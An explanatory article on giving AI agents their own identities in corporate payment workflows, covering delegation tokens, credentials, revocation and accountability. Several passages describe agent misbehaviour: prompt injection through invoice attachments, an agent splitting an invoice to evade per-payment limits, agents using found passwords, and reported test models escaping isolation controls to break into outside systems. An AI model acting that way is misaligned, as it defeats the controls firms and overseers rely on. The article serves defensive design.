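# Separate identities for AI agents and human escalation of denied actions in financial workflows

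## How payments are controlled, and what changes when an AI agent makes them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as a payment system. Banks and corporate finance departments have started to give agents work that clerks used to do, such as preparing payments, reconciling accounts and correcting account details. A firm that does this has to decide early on whether the agent gets its own login or uses that of the person who runs it. The firm also has to decide what happens when the agent attempts an action it isn't authorized to take, including whether a human with more authority can then approve it.

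Separate agent identities and human escalation both build on payment controls that are much older than AI agents. Most of those controls were designed on the assumption that a person is behind each login.

### From invoice to release

A supplier delivers goods and sends an invoice. A clerk in accounts payable, the part of a finance department that pays suppliers, compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record. If all three match, the clerk looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's supplier file and enters a payment with the amount, account and date. A second person reviews the entry and approves it. The company's system releases the payment only after this approval, by sending the instruction to the bank, which moves the money. Later, someone compares the bank statement with the company's books.

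Releasing a payment is the main concern, because it can be impossible to undo. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, gives its examiners a guide to large electronic payments called *Wire Transfers* (2025). The guide describes settlement over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment network, as immediate, final and irrevocable, for any sum from one dollar to just under a billion. A company that notices its mistake a minute later has to ask the recipient for the money back. Most of the work of controlling payments is therefore done before release. US federal agencies follow the same principle, as their rulebook from Congress's audit office, the GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), gives priority to controls that prevent a loss.

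### The controls, and the losses behind them

Maker-checker is the rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a short guide for Citi's business customers, lists four dangers that the rule guards against: scams that fool one employee, stolen passwords, errors such as a mistyped account number, and theft by staff. The rule protects against all four because one person can't complete a payment alone.

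This protection also fails whenever the two people aren't really independent. A thief with both passwords can get a payment through, and so can a scammer if the checker looks only at what the maker typed. Kayhan recommends having at least three possible checkers for each transaction, so that holidays and illness don't stop payments, and says firms with too few staff can limit checking to certain types or values. Both suggestions are sensible, but the second lets one person send payments below the threshold without a check.

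Segregation of duties is the wider principle of splitting a process so that nobody controls all of it. For wire transfers the FDIC wants three jobs in different hands: setting access rights, entering payments and approving them. It's easy to overlook the first. An administrator who could also make payments could create an account for a colleague who doesn't exist, and then approve his own transfers under that name. The FDIC's examiners therefore look at whether the people who create and delete users are unable to transact. They also check that nobody who may send wires has more than one set of credentials, since a person with two logins can be maker and checker at once. (An employee who has her own login and also directs an agent with another comes uncomfortably close to this, which bears on who may approve an agent's payment.)

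The FDIC's list includes dollar limits for the staff who enter or approve payments, restrictions on the time of day and the recipient's country, and special procedures for new beneficiaries. A per-payment limit caps the loss from one bad entry, and a daily limit caps the total loss from several in a day.

The procedures for new beneficiaries guard against a different threat, business email compromise. In a common version, a fraudster takes over or imitates a supplier's email account and tells the customer that the supplier has changed banks. The customer's payment for the next genuine invoice then goes to the fraudster. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime, put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025. Only investment fraud caused larger losses, at $8.6 billion. CyberScoop reported from the same FBI data that wire transfers made up most of the business email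 compromise losses. The $3 billion includes other tricks, so it is an upper bound on losses from changed bank details. A good defence is for the customer to telephone the supplier before paying, using the number already on file rather than the one in the email.

The audit log records who did what and when. It doesn't stop payments, but it deters some people from theft by making it harder to hide, and it lets investigators work out what happened. For this to work, whoever the log records must be unable to alter it. The FDIC applies similar reasoning to reconciliation, the comparison of payments sent with payments intended, and asks for reports or logs from a different system.

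All of these controls still depend on people. *Internal Control*, an older handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, warns that even well-trained staff "can become distracted, careless, tired, or confused." In August 2020, while processing a loan transaction for the cosmetics company Revlon, Citibank mistakenly sent lenders about $894 million of its own money. According to Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer*, a law firm's account of the case, three employees had to review and approve the transaction first, and all three misunderstood how to enter it. The extra reviews therefore didn't catch the error. In *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, a federal judge let the lenders who had refused to return the money keep it, but Citibank got the ruling reversed on appeal.

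People can also get around controls. *Approval workflows*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, advises organisations to confirm that nobody can override or bypass an approval step, even under pressure or coercion. That test applies equally to software working to complete a task.

### Identity, and what an agent does that a script does not

Maker-checker compares two identities, a limit applies to an identity, and a log records what each identity did. If the system is wrong about who is using an account, it applies all these controls to the wrong party.

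Identification is the step in which a person or program states which account it is using, as a clerk does by typing a user name. Authentication is the step in which the system checks that statement by asking for a credential, which is proof such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a piece of data that a system issues and later accepts as proof). Authorization is the decision about what the account may do, for example enter payments but not approve them.

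Software has long had its own accounts. In a scripted payment run, for example, a program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Every evening it collects the invoices that staff have approved, writes them into a file and sends the file to the bank. If a supplier's record has no account number, the program skips the invoice or stops with an error, and a clerk resolves the problem in the morning.

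An AI agent starts from a goal, such as getting this week's invoices paid, and works out the steps as it goes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is planning a project on such software. The draft that opened the project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes systems that take in instructions, use them to gather more context from other sources, process the results and may then act. An agent can repeat these steps several times, fetching new data or tools for the model each time. The project covers agents because they can decide on an action and then take it. It excludes systems that use only a language model and its training data, as well as those that look up documents to improve their answers.

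An agent can deal with the invoice that made the script stop by searching old correspondence for the missing account number, comparing it with earlier payments, and filling it in. The risk comes from the same ability. NIST staff warn in *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post that draws on comments on the draft, that agents can unpredictably try several paths to a goal and may use tools or data that nobody expected them to use. They think tight permissions reduce the danger but don't remove it, because an agent may still exploit a software flaw or find credentials that somebody left unsecured. The usual security rule is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply that rule when the agent's necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but leave the question open.

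An agent also takes in different input from a script. The script reads an invoice as a row in a database, whereas an agent may read the whole document and the email it came with as text, which can contain instructions. Security specialists use the term "prompt injection" for planting instructions in material that an AI model will read. For example, a sentence in an attachment saying that the finance director has already approved the payment might sway an agent, though it has no effect on a script.

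### How banks use agents, and how they restrain them

BNY, a large US custody bank, already uses AI agents for problems that a script cannot solve. Its chief executive, Robin Vince, told a conference in November 2025 that the bank had more than 100 "digital employees", according to ABA Banking Journal's *From process efficiency to 'digital employees'* (2025). Some of them diagnose and repair payment instructions that lack key details, and human staff review the work. A few months earlier, PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that some banks' agents have company logins and that BNY's do not have broad access to company information.

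Preparing or repairing a payment requires much less authority than releasing one. PYMNTS's trade-press article *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* makes the same distinction. It gives the example of an accounts-payable agent that may reconcile invoices and flag discrepancies but can't release funds without escalating the request to a human who has the authority to decide it.

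In November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting the agents they had built themselves (*US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*). The banks were responding to cybersecurity tests in July, in which models from the AI company OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Several banks then set up teams to find out how the models had got past the controls and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses.

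One source told Reuters that banks now treat agents "more like employees", with clearly defined credentials, permissions and limits. The same source said that banks need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. Two sources described banks adding agents to their existing identity and access programmes. Much of this applies existing wire-transfer controls to agents. One source described limits on how long an agent may keep working and how much it may do. These contain the damage much as a clerk's daily limit does. Banks are also separating passwords, activity records and critical security controls more firmly from agents, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of its own actions. Three sources said that some of the access controls already existed and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them.

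The comparison with employees is limited, because an agent can create processes that keep running after it stops. Four sources said that banks were reviewing "kill switches", which would disconnect a malfunctioning or compromised agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. Reuters did not report that any bank has such a switch in place. Stopping an agent can also stop the loan processing or fraud detection that depends on it, so banks are testing backup processes, according to one source. They are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using a human employee's credentials. One source concluded from the July incident that written instructions alone may not keep an agent from unwanted actions. If that is right, payment limits should be enforced in the payment system, where the agent cannot override them, rather than only written into its instructions.

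Reuters based its account of these measures on unnamed sources, with several details coming from a single source, and didn't link any of the internal measures to a particular bank. It also reported that no bank had yet suffered an incident of this kind. Nobody outside the banks can yet tell how well these precautions work.

Some bank customers have reportedly given their passwords to AI agents. A bank may then struggle to tell the agent from the account holder, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Several large US banks have restricted such outside agents. It remains unresolved who is responsible when an agent makes a payment the customer didn't intend.

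### An invented case

In this invented case, Dana is a payables clerk at a company that buys parts from several hundred suppliers. As the operator of an AI agent called ap-agent-07, she sets its tasks and runs it. The agent may pay known suppliers up to €10,000 per invoice and €50,000 a day, and the payment system checks each request against those limits. Omar, a treasury manager, can approve larger payments.

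In a hypothetical example, a company receives an invoice for €48,200 from a supplier it has paid for years. Two days earlier, somebody changed the supplier's bank details in the company's supplier file. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or a fraudster may have written a convincing email, and there is no way to tell which from the invoice.

The amount is nearly five times the agent's limit for one invoice, but it would fit within the daily limit with €1,800 to spare. Five payments of €9,640 would each be under the invoice limit and would total €48,200. A script would split the invoice this way only if a programmer had written it to, whereas an agent trying to get the invoice paid might do so without being told. The system would catch this only by adding up all the payments against the same invoice.

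The limits do not check the bank details. If the same supplier had billed €8,200, ap-agent-07 could have sent the money to the new account with no human involved, unless the company treats a known supplier with a new account as a new beneficiary. The invented invoice triggers a control only because the sum is large.

Dana set the task, the agent chose the steps, and Omar may later approve the payment. Which of them is making the payment, and what should happen when the system refuses it?

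## What it means for an agent to have its own identity

A payment system can identify the sender of a request only by the credentials that come with it. In the invented case, the company can give ap-agent-07 credentials in four ways. It can let the agent use an account that several programs share, let it log in as Dana, give it its own identity with authority delegated by Dana, or give it its own identity with permanent authority to pay. The agent might do the same work under each arrangement, but the log and the limits that the payment system applies would differ.

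### Four log lines for one payment

A request to pay the invented €48,200 invoice would leave one of these lines, depending on the arrangement:

```
Shared account       10:42:07  user=svc-payables             pay EUR 48,200.00  inv 7731
Impersonation        10:42:07  user=dana                     pay EUR 48,200.00  inv 7731
Delegation           10:42:07  user=dana actor=ap-agent-07   pay EUR 48,200.00  inv 7731
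Standing authority   10:42:07  user=ap-agent-07              pay EUR 48,200.00  inv 7731
```

svc-payables is a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than to a person. Here the agent shares it with the nightly payment script and a reconciliation program. An investigator who sees the account name learns only that something with the password requested the payment. To identify it, she has to compare the time of the request with the logs of every program that uses the account, if those logs exist. The shared account also needs limits high enough for whichever program makes the largest payments, so the agent's own €10,000 limit can't be set on it.

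*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (strings of characters that programs send in place of a password), and that only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right. The paper takes both figures from another publication.

Impersonation means that an agent acts under a person's credentials, so the log shows only that person. If an agent enters a payment as Dana, the log entry is the same as if she had entered it herself. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard also known as RFC 8693, defines impersonation in much the same way. The impersonator has the other party's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from" that party there. An investigator would question Dana, who might never have seen the invoice. The agent also gets Dana's limits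 instead of its own, so if she could enter payments of €60,000, it could too.

A program can also impersonate somebody with a token instead of a password. Jones covers such tokens, which can be restricted to a limited time, limited purposes or a single use. These restrictions reduce the damage an agent can do, but the agent's name still doesn't appear in the payment log.

Delegation means that an agent acts under its own identity with limited authority from a person or firm, and the record names both the agent and whoever authorized it. The investigator can check ap-agent-07's records for that minute and ask Dana what she told it to do. The log entry doesn't include her instruction, and would be the same whether she had said "Pay invoice 7731" or "clear the backlog before lunch". Recording both names also helps with maker-checker, because the payment system can refuse an approval from Dana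 as well as from the agent.

Standing authority suits work that no person starts, such as an overnight run that pays small invoices. The log line then lists only the agent, so an investigator needs a register of agents to find its owner, the person or unit that must answer for it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) wouldn't allow this arrangement, because its framework gives an agent an identity distinct from any user's but lets it act only with a user's delegation. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, expects some agents to alternate between working independently and working for a user. South argues that an agent acting on its own needs its own credentials, permissions and audit trail.

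If the log had to name a user for the two-in-the-morning run, it would name somebody who was asleep and look more informative than it is. Recording a standing authority with a registered owner seems more accurate. When a person does set the task, as Dana does in the invented case, recording the delegation loses less information.

Writers use "delegation" and "impersonation" inconsistently. Ibrahim and Li list several kinds of delegation, including ones that cover only certain actions or resources, ones that expire, ones that the agent may pass on only a fixed number of times, and ones that several people must authorise together. They also include "full delegation", which has no constraints and which they equate with impersonation. Jones instead distinguishes the two by whether the agent keeps a visible identity. Whether the agent is visible and whether its authority is limited are separate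 questions. A token that names both Dana and ap-agent-07 makes for a good log, but it can still give the agent too much authority by letting it do everything that Dana may do.

### Model, agent, instance and workload

The name ap-agent-07 could refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (a particular configuration with its instructions and tools), and the workload (the process or container that runs on a machine). They treat a running copy of the agent and the process that hosts it as one thing, but it's useful to separate these too, because one process may work through several tasks, and a long task may continue in a new process after a restart.

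| What the identifier names | In the invented case | What changes or ends it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind ap-agent-07 | Retraining or replacement | Finding every agent that a faulty model affects |
| Configured agent | ap-agent-07, with its instructions, tools and limits | An edit to any of these | Assigning limits and an owner |
| Running instance | The copy that handled the €48,200 invoice | The end of the task | Finding out which of several copies misbehaved |
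| Workload | The process on a company server that hosted that copy | A restart or a move to another machine | Tracing a break-in to one server |

A single label can't identify all four, because they don't correspond one to one and they last for different lengths of time. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. If the invented company ran three copies of ap-agent-07 and attached the €50,000 daily limit to each copy, the agent could pay out €150,000 a day. If the company attached the limit to the model instead, a travel-booking agent built on the same model would use up the payables allowance.

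An agent's registered identity can also stay valid after an attacker swaps the model behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) describes this attack and proposes tying the identity to a fingerprint of the model and to measurements of the agent's behaviour, so that a swap would show up. The method was designed for open networks whose members don't trust one another. It would be awkward for a finance department that rents its model from a vendor, because the department doesn't have the weights to fingerprint. The department could at least log the version name that the vendor reports.

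Even a perfect fingerprint wouldn't reveal a prompt injection, which changes what the agent does without touching the model or the credentials.

### A token for one payment

Under delegation, two names have to reach the payment system in a form that the agent can't forge. The usual tool is OAuth 2.0, a family of standards that lets a program use somebody's account at a service without the password. The program gets a token from an authorization server that the service trusts, and presents it with each request. OAuth Token Exchange describes how a program trades one token for another.

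In the invented case, Dana logs in and the authorization server issues a token that represents her. The server may add a "may_act" field to the token, which identifies ap-agent-07 as allowed to act for her. The agent uses its credentials to get its own token. It then sends both tokens to the server, Dana's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and requests a new token for the payment system. The server checks both, applies the company's policy and issues the new token.

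If the agent sends only Dana's token, the result can only be impersonation. Sending its own token as well doesn't guarantee delegation, because Jones lets the server's policy determine whether the new token names both parties. A company that wants delegation has to configure its server to require it.

With invented values, the new token might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
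  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "ap-agent-07" },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "nbf": 1794220927,
  "exp": 1794220987,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "48200.00" },
    "creditorName": "(the supplier)",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the account now in the supplier file)" }
  }]
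}
```

The "iss" field names the server that issued the token. The "sub" field names the subject, Dana, for whom the agent is acting. The "act" field names the current actor, ap-agent-07. It only identifies the agent, so it has no expiry date of its own. If another firm might also have an ap-agent-07, the "act" field needs to include the issuer's name too.

The audience, "aud", is the system the token is for. If the agent tried the token at the payroll system, that system should reject it. The fields "nbf" and "exp" give the start and end of the token's validity in seconds since the beginning of 1970, and here they are one minute apart. An example in the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* also uses a token that lasts a minute.

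The last field comes from a different standard. OAuth tokens usually carry a scope, a short label such as "payments", which might let the agent pay anyone any sum. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) instead provides a structured description of the permitted action. Its main example is a transfer of €123.50 to one merchant's account. The authorization server must refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. The description can go wherever a scope can, so a company can combine it with Token Exchange.

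On the facts of the invented case, the agent shouldn't get this token yet. The sum is above its limit, so either the authorization server should decline to issue the token or the payment system should refuse the payment. The example shows what the permission would look like once Omar had allowed it. (Tying his approval to this payment and no other is a job for the escalation process.)

The account number is still the recently changed one. The token prevents the agent from paying a different account or a larger sum, but if the change was fraudulent, the token authorises a payment to the fraudster.

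The description also doesn't limit how often the agent may use the token. The payment system has to keep track of the tokens it has accepted, or the agent could pay the invoice twice within the minute. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to tell whether one description asks for more than another, since the fields mean different things at different services. Suppose ap-agent-07 already held permission for the invented €48,200 payment and asked for permission to pay €9,640 to the same account. The new request is smaller only if the company deducts it from the €48,200, and a generic comparison of the two descriptions can't show whether it does.

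### Proving which program is asking

The exchange is only as reliable as the authorization server's evidence that the program using the name ap-agent-07 is that agent. The quickest solution is to store a permanent API key for the agent in a configuration file.

NIST argues that this repeats an old mistake. A static key doesn't prove who is using it, because it works for anyone who has a copy. People often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs that many others can read, and an agent that carries one across several tools and networks creates more chances for a leak. The key also tends to give access to everything the service offers. Companies commonly run short-lived agents whose credentials don't always expire with them.

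Sharing credentials also undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who carried out a transaction so that the person can't credibly deny it. NIST singles out financial transactions as an area that needs it. If Dana lets an agent use her login, she can deny any payment by blaming the agent, and she may also have to answer for payments she knew nothing about. An agent that runs on her laptop under her user account causes the same problem, because it acts as her and can reach whatever she can reach.

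NIST's alternative is to give every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. NIST bases this on past security incidents and industry comments. NIST doesn't measure how often agents leak keys or how much money firms lose as a result. But copied keys are a well-understood weakness that isn't specific to AI, so the argument needs little new evidence.

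SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, removes the need for a permanent key. When a process starts and asks for an identity, software called SPIRE checks properties of the process, such as the machine it's running on. SPIRE then issues a short-lived identity document and renews it automatically. The process and the services it contacts use these documents to authenticate each other.

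SPIFFE identifies the workload. In the words of Otsuka and colleagues, it authenticates the container and not the content. The invented company would still have to ensure that only ap-agent-07's software could run in that container. SPIFFE wouldn't show which model the agent was calling or whether a malicious email had misled it.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft but don't prevent it. A thief who copies a one-minute token has less than a minute to use it, but that may be long enough for a program to send irrevocable payments. Proof of possession reduces the risk further. Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Under Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent has a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The agent signs each request with the private key, so a thief needs that key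 as well as the token. For bank transfers and other transactions that are hard to reverse, South recommends FAPI, a set of security rules from the OpenID Foundation. FAPI requires strict logging of consent and tokens that only their rightful holder can use.

None of this helps much when the agent itself goes wrong, because the agent holds the key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that keep credentials away from the agent. In one, a custodian program holds the credentials, checks that the user has approved the operation, and carries it out. This is attractive for payments because an agent that has read a malicious email can't give away a password it doesn't have.

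Older systems can undo some of these gains. If a payment system can't read a token with two names in it, South suggests a gateway that checks the modern token and then contacts the payment system with the simple key it expects. The payment system's log will then show only the gateway, as if the company still used a shared service account. Dana's and the agent's names will appear only in the gateway's log, so the company should write the same transaction number in both logs.

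### Agents that pass work on

An agent may give part of its job to another agent. Suppose that ap-agent-07, in the invented case, leaves the submission of payments to a sub-agent called pay-sub-02. The sub-agent exchanges the token for a new one, in which the "act" field has two layers:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "pay-sub-02",
  "act": { "sub": "ap-agent-07" }
}
```

The outer name identifies the current actor, and the inner name identifies the one before it. Each further hand-off would add a layer, with the earliest agent innermost, so an investigator could see the order in which the agents handled the work.

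The payment system must not use this history when it decides whether to allow the payment. Under the IETF standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and a system that controls access must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. If the invented company has set a €10,000 limit for ap-agent-07 but forgotten to set one for pay-sub-02, the payment system isn't supposed to apply the first agent's limit just because that agent's name appears in the inner layer. The authorization server has to enforce the limit earlier, by refusing to issue the sub-agent a token for more than ap-agent-07 could pay.

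Authority may shrink at each hand-off but must never grow, a principle security specialists call attenuation. South describes two ways to enforce it. With Token Exchange, the agent goes back to the authorization server for each narrower token, which takes time but keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits instead let the holder create a more restricted version without contacting the issuer. That is faster, but nobody has yet solved the problem of cancelling tokens that agents have passed on in this way. For a company that makes payments, central control and simpler revocation seem worth the delay.

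Attenuation only guarantees that a sub-agent has no more authority than the agent above it. According to Zhou and Zhang, the choice of permissions may depend on an AI model, and if the model grants too much at the start, sub-agents can still have too much authority even when each step narrows their permissions.

Ibrahim and Li's system keeps all delegations in a graph and checks it at each request. An agent gets access only if a chain of delegations leads back to a user who has that access, and only while the agent is working in the right context. If Dana lost her access to a set of supplier records, agents whose access depended on hers would lose it at the next check. The system therefore uses earlier links in the chain to decide access, which the IETF rule doesn't allow. But it needs one central service that all the agents can reach.

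That assumption fails once the chain leaves the company. Suppose, in the invented case, that pay-sub-02 passes the payment to an agent at an outside payment provider, which then instructs the bank. The company issued some of the identities in the chain and the provider issued others. The bank would have to verify that the company had authorised ap-agent-07, that the provider hadn't dropped or invented a link, and that nobody had widened the authority on the way. South explains that SPIFFE doesn't solve this because it depends on control over the infrastructure, which separate firms don't share.

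Several proposals address the gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says that Token Exchange lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain of delegation. Krishnan works at JPMorgan Chase, so at least one large bank has staff working on the problem. The draft proposes six formats. Some disclose the full chain, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. A company may have good reasons to hide its internal agents from a bank, but the bank then has less to check.

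McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, also finds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Even with a common format, the recipient of a token would still have to decide whether to believe what it contains. According to McGuinness, that decision typically depends partly on a trust framework or an agreement between two parties, and the issuer's name isn't always enough.

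Both proposals are drafts. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that nobody had yet deployed a standard for verifying chains with several steps. For now, a bank can authenticate the firm that contacts it directly, but it largely has to rely on contracts and that firm's word for the earlier links.

### Issuing, changing and withdrawing an identity

An agent's identity is of little use if nobody knows where the agent came from. The Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting AI models to tools, has relied on a feature that lets programs register themselves and receive credentials automatically. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous programs with no link to a developer, an organisation or anyone accountable. A company that lets agents make payments should want a named owner on file for each agent before it gets its first credential.

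Many companies already have a process that could do this. They use a standard called SCIM to create, change and remove staff accounts as people join, move and leave. An experimental extension would add a type of record for agents that includes their owners and group memberships. In the invented example, ap-agent-07 would then get its access in much the same way as a new clerk.

Changes are harder to handle for agents than for clerks, because there's no obvious point at which an edited agent becomes a different one. If the company replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, ap-agent-07 may behave quite differently under the same name. Giving it a new identity after each edit would break up its history, but keeping the old one would hide the edit. A sensible compromise is to keep the name and record the model and instruction versions with every action. South describes a similar identity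 token that includes the agent's model, provider and version.

Owners and operators change too. If Dana moves to another department, the agent shouldn't stop working or keep using her authority, which is another practical reason not to run it under her login.

Revocation stops an agent from using its current credentials, while de-provisioning removes the identity itself and its permissions in every connected system. South considers de-provisioning the proper response to a compromised agent, because after revocation alone the identity may still be registered and trusted elsewhere.

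Jones writes that Token Exchange doesn't create a tight link between the original token and the new one. Some systems may cancel the new token when the original is cancelled, but the standard doesn't require them to. If the invented company cancelled Dana's token at 10:42:30 and the system didn't pass the cancellation on, a one-minute payment token issued to the agent at 10:42:07 would work for another 37 seconds. A one-hour token, which also appears in the standard's examples, could keep working for most of an hour.

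The Shared Signals Framework, another OpenID Foundation standard, lets systems notify each other of a revocation almost immediately. South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, since an agent can do a lot in a short time. The credential for the hypothetical €48,200 payment should allow only one.

Authority is harder to withdraw when agents are shared or have sub-agents. If Dana and a colleague both delegate to one agent and the company withdraws Dana's authority, the agent should lose hers and keep the colleague's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that removes a single link between two parties and preserves access to a shared agent as long as another independent path supports it. They also note that a sub-agent can carry on after the agent above it has changed its plan, so stopping ap-agent-07 doesn't necessarily stop pay-sub-02. Banks face the same difficulty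 with their proposed kill switches.

### A customer's agent with the customer's password

The arrangements above assume that a firm controls the agents that use its systems. But a bank's customer may give her own agent her online banking password and ask it to pay her electricity bill. By the definitions used here, the agent is impersonating her, although in everyday language she has delegated the job. The agent has no identity of its own at the bank, and the log shows only the customer. Her permission doesn't change this, because the definition depends on what the record shows.

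The customer is the operator, but the bank's systems have no place to record that, or to record anyone as the agent's owner. The only payment limits the bank applies are the customer's. The password may also let the agent add a new payee or change her contact details, neither of which it needs to do to pay an electricity bill. If the payment goes wrong and she blames the agent, the bank can't tell from its log whether the payment was made by the agent, the customer or a thief with the same password.

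Banks can't count on recognising agents by their behaviour. Some agents operate a browser, clicking and typing as a person would. South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's, and notes that they bypass the controls firms build into their APIs. NIST says that firms have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents. The FIDO standards body is looking at ways to issue agents with credentials linked to their users' identities, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

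Other proposals cover parts of the problem. Web Bot Auth would let the company that runs an agent sign the agent's web requests, so that a bank could see whose software was visiting. The signature wouldn't show that a customer had agreed to a particular payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses that agreement. The customer signs a digital statement of what she wants, and later signs a second one for the specific purchase. If she has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the second statement itself, as long as the purchase meets her conditions exactly.

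A bank could also use the standard OAuth process. The customer logs in to the bank herself, reviews and approves the agent's request, and the bank issues the agent a limited token. If the token identifies the agent as well as the customer, this is delegation, and it gives the bank much better information than a borrowed password does. It also takes more effort than typing a password into a chat window, and NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials until the secure method is also easy. A bank that blocks outside agents without offering such a method may encourage customers to hide their use of agents.

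## Whether a separate identity makes anyone accountable

Suppose that, in the invented case, the €48,200 goes to the recently changed account, which turns out to belong to a fraudster. The company will want to know which actor sent the payment (attribution), who has to explain it (answerability) and who bears the loss (liability). People use "accountability" for all three, but giving ap-agent-07 its own identity directly helps only with attribution.

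The three questions can have different answers. The log may attribute the payment to ap-agent-07. The agent can generate an explanation for the payment, but the company can't discipline it, so the agent's owner (say, the head of accounts payable) must explain what happened. The loss probably stays with the company, which still owes the supplier €48,200. Knowing which employees had approved Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment, for example, didn't settle whether the lenders could keep the money.

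### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument that separate identities produce accountability has four premises:

1. To hold somebody accountable for a payment, a firm has to know who did what.
2. Shared credentials hide who did what.
3. A separate identity for each agent reveals it.
4. The record then leads to somebody who can answer for the payment.

The second premise is the safest, although "hide" can be too strong because other logs sometimes show which program was using a shared account. Many firms would struggle to identify which agent was using one. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into what their agents communicate to each other.

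The first premise is false for some kinds of liability. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that the law can hold a corporation responsible for wrongdoing by its staff even when nobody knows which employee did it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends moving to strict liability to stop firms from using an agent's independent reasoning as an excuse. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault, so a victim might never need to see the log.

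The firm still needs to know which agent acted. It has to cancel the right credential to stop further losses, and find the agent's other payments and the instruction or model that caused them to repair the damage. Before disciplining a clerk, it has to know whether the clerk set a reasonable task or helped the fraudster. It also needs evidence of what went wrong to recover money from a vendor, an insurer or a dishonest employee. Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody can begin to assess a negligence claim before identifying the AI that acted and the person who sent it. So the first premise holds for accountability inside the firm and for claims based on fault, but not for every claim against the firm.

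The third premise holds only if ap-agent-07 alone can use its credentials and it never acts under another identity. A clean record under its own name doesn't prove that the agent behaved well, because it might have found Dana's password in an old email and used that instead.

An agent's sole use of a key also doesn't show that it is following the company's instructions. If a prompt injection causes the agent to make a payment, the agent's name in the log is still correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the company's own instructions led to the payment.

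The other condition is a log that the agent can't alter. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the fingerprints in every later entry, and the company can detect even that if it keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent can't reach. But a hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so the payment system should write the log itself rather than record the agent's description of what it did.

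*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* goes further, dismissing agents' self-explanations as a "post-hoc mirage" and relying only on records that the infrastructure captures as the agent acts. That may be too harsh, since Arbel and colleagues cite research in which language models reliably identified their own goals. But it makes little difference in a payment dispute, because if ap-agent-07 reports that it relied on a certain email, the investigator still has to find and read that email.

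### Finding somebody who can answer

A register of agents gives the investigator a name, but it may be the name of a manager who has since left, or of a junior employee who was listed only because the form required an owner. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers a useful test for such cases, which is that people accountable for an organisation's results must have room to make their own decisions and must want to avoid punishment. The paper is about the democratic legitimacy of bureaucracies, but the test also works for a finance department.

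In the invented company, the head of accounts payable passes if she can lower the agent's limits, stop it and reject a new version, and if its failures count against her. A consultant who configured the agent and then moved on had discretion over it but faces no consequences if it fails. The junior employee named on the form could lose his job over an agent he has no power to change.

That employee is in a moral crumple zone (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system.

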